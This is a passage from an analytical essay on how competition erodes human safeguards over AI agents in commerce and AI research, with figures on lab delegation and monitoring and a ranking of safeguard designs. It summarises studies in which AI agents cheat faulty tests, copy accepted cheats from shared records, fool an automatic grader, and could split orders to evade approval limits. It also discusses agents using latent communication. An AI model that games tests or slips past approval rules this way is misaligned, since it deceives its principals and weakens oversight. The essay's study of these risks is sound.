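A voluntary pledge to keep the review is much weaker than an enforced rule, because each firm saves money by breaking it. Suppose two such firms compete. If both keep the review, each pays 40 cents an order, and if both drop it, each bears 50 cents in losses. If only one drops it, that firm takes 30 cents of profit from the other, so its net cost falls to 20 cents and the other's rises to 70. Each firm therefore saves 20 cents by dropping the review, whatever the other does. Both end up bearing 50 cents an order instead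 of 40, and their customers bear another 50 cents.

The firms would thus be better off under an enforced rule, and might ask for one. To deter violations, the expected penalty must exceed the 20 cents a firm saves per order by breaking the rule. If an inspector catches one violation in 50, the fine must be more than $10 per order.

The model treats the safeguard as effective, but a firm may have good reason to doubt that it is. Competition also removes steps that aren't worth keeping, such as approving each payment of a fifth of a cent. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so replacing approvals with the classifier could make users safer, though it would give them less say over what their agents do. A firm that calculated the losses honestly might still make that change.

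### What AI laboratories have delegated

AI laboratories are a useful place to look for erosion of these safeguards because they compete intensely and have the most capable agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

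Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each kind was. A model might overrate its own contribution, but this would affect both months and could hardly explain the whole increase.

People also review very little of what the agents do. In August, a monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority reach a human reviewer, or about one in 2,000. This resembles the tiered oversight that Tomašev and colleagues propose, with very few cases reaching the top tier.

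Delegation on this scale supports the premise that human steps are costly, but it doesn't prove that competition is the cause, since Anthropic might have delegated as much without any rivals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* hints that competition plays a part, because it says the company would expect the figures to shift if laboratories coordinated on the pace of development.

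A laboratory that delegates research to AI may also progress much faster. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought research done by AI probably explained most of the acceleration. If that is right, a laboratory that insisted on human researchers for every step would quickly fall behind.

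Competition also limited what METR could publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out details that could help rival developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions also kept the evidence from the public.

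Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, see similar pressure on models' written reasoning, which people can currently read in part. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), they found a worrying decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They warned that competition could weaken companies' motive to improve transparency, and suggested that regulation could help. They also think companies can keep building more capable models if they design for transparency from the start. Their employer competes with OpenAI, so they have an interest in criticising Astra, but Google would face the same pressure. Competition would also favour latent communication, which saves agents the time they spend writing to one another.

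### Where people are still needed

Other laboratories' reports describe a larger role for people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

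Within weeks, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both this and the earlier statement can be true if agents speed up many parts of the work and people are still the bottleneck in others.

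OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division, in which people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now finish, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running models efficiently.

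These figures count against the claim that people have already lost their place, but they are weaker evidence that safeguards resist competition. If a programmer steers a code change because the agent would otherwise get it wrong, her employer gains nothing by removing her and needs no rule to keep her. Once agents can make the same change reliably, she will stay only if someone wants her there as a check. The 88% therefore mostly measures how much agents still need help. OpenAI's decisions about release are closer to a true safeguard, because people would have a reason to make them even if a model could.

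The same distinction applies to couriers and reviewers. An agent will keep paying a courier to carry a sofa as long as robots do it worse or cost more, but a reviewer who catches one error in seven has a much less secure job.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Safeguards may also erode without any firm deciding to drop them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so correct code failed it. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced whatever the faulty test expected, which its instructions forbade.

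Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could read a shared record that showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance only reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the record still cheated.

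In teams that started with an empty record, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, with no earlier example of cheating to copy. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

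To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the final rate was 12% instead of 30%.

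A market could easily contain a similar trap. Suppose a shopping agent must get approval for purchases above $100, and it reads in a shared log that another agent split a $180 order into two $90 orders, both of which the shop accepted. It might do the same, although neither its principal nor its maker has relaxed the rule. A readable record helps people find such tricks, but other agents may also learn them from it. It would be safer to hide accepted violations from agents than to leave them visible and mark them as rejected, while keeping the full record for people and auditors.

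Google DeepMind found something similar when it gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and 14% of the agents eventually cheated. According to the website tbreak, after 37 genuine proofs, the trick helped to clear the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules, which is a small-scale example of the erosion argument's last premise.

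Neither study shows that competition caused the cheating, and both use tasks far from shopping. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But the results show that a rule in an agent's instructions can fail quickly once the agent sees it broken successfully. A spending limit that a wallet enforces in ordinary code doesn't have this weakness.

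### What customers reward

Shopping agents already favour speed, since many take the first offer they receive. Consumers are more cautious, and only a minority in the survey PYMNTS reported would let an agent authorise payments. A shopping service that asks for approval before paying may attract more customers than it loses, at least for now. Meta seems to have expected this, as it launched Muse with a checkpoint before each purchase.

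Customers can reward only the safeguards they notice. A shopper can see whether her agent asks before it pays, but not whether the marketplace's reviewers have three minutes or twenty seconds for each case. In Anthropic's office market, people with weaker agents didn't notice that they got worse prices. A firm that wanted to save money could keep the visible confirmation screen and cut back on the review that customers don't see.

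People may also come to trust agents as they get used to them. Most Claude Code users have switched off at least some permission requests. If shoppers behave the same way, they will ask to approve purchases when they first use an agent, then turn approvals off after a few months without trouble. This would be their own choice, so a rule that forced every shopper to approve every purchase would be hard to defend. A better rule would let shoppers turn approvals off for groceries and keep them for anything they can't return.

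Individual choice can't preserve a safeguard that works only if everyone uses it. A cautious shopper can keep approving her agent's purchases whatever her neighbours do. But an hourly auction doesn't help the potter if her customers can buy from an instant marketplace instead, though a few of them may like the auction. Tomašev and colleagues expect a race for faster negotiation, which could continue even if everyone in it would be better off without it, as the race for speed in finance has.

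### Who bears the loss

A firm bears more of the loss from some mistakes than from others. If Ms Adams's agent orders 60 bowls instead of six, she may have a claim against its maker, but some shops' terms treat the agent's choice as hers. A large and obvious loss, such as a $900 payment for a flat that doesn't exist, brings complaints, refunds and bad publicity. If the agent overpays by $2, however, she will probably never find out, and the maker bears none of the loss. Competition is therefore least likely to correct small, frequent losses.

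Some of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the firm. Permeability depends on what all exchanges do together, so an exchange that removes its controls saves their full cost but bears only a fraction of the damage if a crash spreads. Suppose the controls cost $1 million a year and prevent $5 million in expected losses, of which the exchange and its customers would bear $500,000. Even an exchange that cared about its customers as much as itself would remove the controls. Making exchanges liable to their customers wouldn't change that, but a rule that applied to all exchanges could.

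### Gatekeepers

The weakest of the four premises is that nobody can exclude careless firms. A gatekeeper, such as a card network, a marketplace or a regulator, can stop a transaction by refusing it. If a card network refused any agent's payment without a signed mandate, a shopping service that dropped mandates would lose its card sales. If the service earned $2 on each order and 80% of its orders were paid by card, dropping mandates would cost it an average of $1.60 an order, compared with the 20 cents it saves by skipping a safeguard in the earlier example.

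A gatekeeper can refuse an agent's purchase only if it can tell that an agent is involved. When an agent uses a store's ordinary pages and pays with a one-time card, the shop and the card network may not know this. The wallet provider that generated the card number does know, so it is often in a better position to require a mandate.

Gatekeepers also face competition, which can discourage them from requiring safeguards. Suppose a card network keeps 0.2% of each order, or 44 cents on an average agent order of $218, and mandates would save it 3 cents an order in disputes. If it alone requires them and 10% of orders move to another network, it loses 4.4 cents in fees per original order and saves only 2.7 cents. If all the card networks require them together and only 4% of orders leave, for instance because buyers pay in digital tokens instead, each network loses 1.8 cents and saves 2.9 cents.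 Joint standards can protect safeguards that no network would impose alone. They also let rivals agree on terms, so competition authorities have reason to watch them.

Even a strict card network can check the form of a safeguard more easily than its substance. It can verify that Jonas signed a mandate, but not that he read it. If signatures become compulsory and customers dislike signing, shopping services will compete to ask for them as rarely as possible. The easiest way is to have each customer sign one mandate with a high limit and no list of items. The network would have no reason to refuse the purchases because the signatures would be valid, even though customers had approved almost nothing about what was bought.

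### Who writes the standards

Much depends on common rules, and most of those who write them are companies with a stake in the result. Card networks own EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, and Google, OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase wrote the main protocols that agents use for checkout and payment.

Card networks handle disputes, so they have good reason to want proof of what a customer allowed. Clear evidence makes disputes cheaper to resolve and fraud harder, which also benefits customers. But requiring each instruction to be registered with a service that the networks control would also make it harder for a new payment company to compete. A consumer can't easily tell whether the networks want such a rule to reduce fraud and dispute costs or to limit competition, because it would do both.

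The dispute between Amazon and Meta shows how closely a company's principles can follow its position in the market. Each can appeal to the public interest, Amazon by citing accountability and Meta by citing customers' freedom to choose which agent helps them. But Amazon's rule would mainly restrict agents, while Meta's would mainly restrict stores.

AI laboratories have begun to cooperate on some standards. Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A protocols, for example, now belong to the same foundation. Laboratories lose little by sharing a message format, because each gains when its agents can reach more tools and customers. Measures of oversight are harder to agree on, since the results could make a laboratory look worse than its rivals. Anthropic chose its own measures and had its own model produce the ratings. It plans to give outside evaluators access to check them, which would make the figures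 more credible. They would be more credible still if several laboratories accepted the same measures and no laboratory could redact the results on its own.

One way to judge a proposed standard is to ask how much it would burden the company proposing it. An identification rule places no burden on Amazon's store. Publishing that only 50 flagged transcripts a week reach a person is at least slightly embarrassing for Anthropic. A standard can be good even if the company proposing it profits, but that company's interests help predict what the standard will leave out. None of A2A, AP2 and x402 requires shops to keep a channel for people without agents. No company involved in developing them would gain from such a requirement, and the people who would, such as the retired man who wants a hotel room in August, were not involved.

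Public bodies could fill some of these gaps. A regulator can require a human channel, a minimum rate at which reviewers catch planted errors, or the participation of consumers' and small sellers' representatives in drafting. Regulators also face competitive pressure if firms can move to a country with looser rules, as in Critch's third story. That pressure is weaker for shopping than for research, because a regulator can apply its rules to every sale to local customers, wherever the agent runs.

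### Which designs would last longest

The designs differ mainly in how much human time they need and whether one gatekeeper can enforce them. Signatures and logs cost little once the software exists, so firms have less reason to drop them. A slow clock makes every buyer wait and works only if trade doesn't move to faster markets. The ranking below is a judgement of how likely each design is to survive without new laws, with the most likely first. It doesn't measure how much each design would help people if it survived.

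| Rank and design | Who pays for it? | Who can enforce it? | How would it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed mandates | Wallets, shops and agents' makers | Wallets and card networks, by refusing payment | People sign high limits with few conditions |
| 2. Identity binding | Agents' makers, and users who have to prove who they are | Shops, marketplaces and payment companies | Agents pass as people on ordinary web pages, or strict checks exclude people without papers |
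| 3. Readable records | Whoever runs the agent | Marketplaces, auditors, and courts that recognise only readable terms | Agents switch to latent messages, or nobody reads the records |
| 4. Checkpoints for large purchases | The marketplace, and buyers who wait | Wallets and marketplaces | Reviewers approve without reading, or users turn the checkpoints off |
| 5. A human channel at the same price | All customers, through slightly higher prices | A regulator that makes test purchases | Shops close it once few people use it |
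| 6. Limits on exchanging agents' currency | Holders who have to wait for their money | All exchanges together, or a financial regulator | One exchange converts freely, or false prices spread without any exchange |
| 7. Minimum pay and a right to refuse for hired workers | Agents' principals | Hiring platforms and labour regulators | Jobs move to platforms without the rules |
| 8. Batch auctions at human speed | Buyers who wait, and fast sellers who lose their advantage | The marketplace, or a regulator if rivals are faster | Buyers and sellers leave for an instant market |
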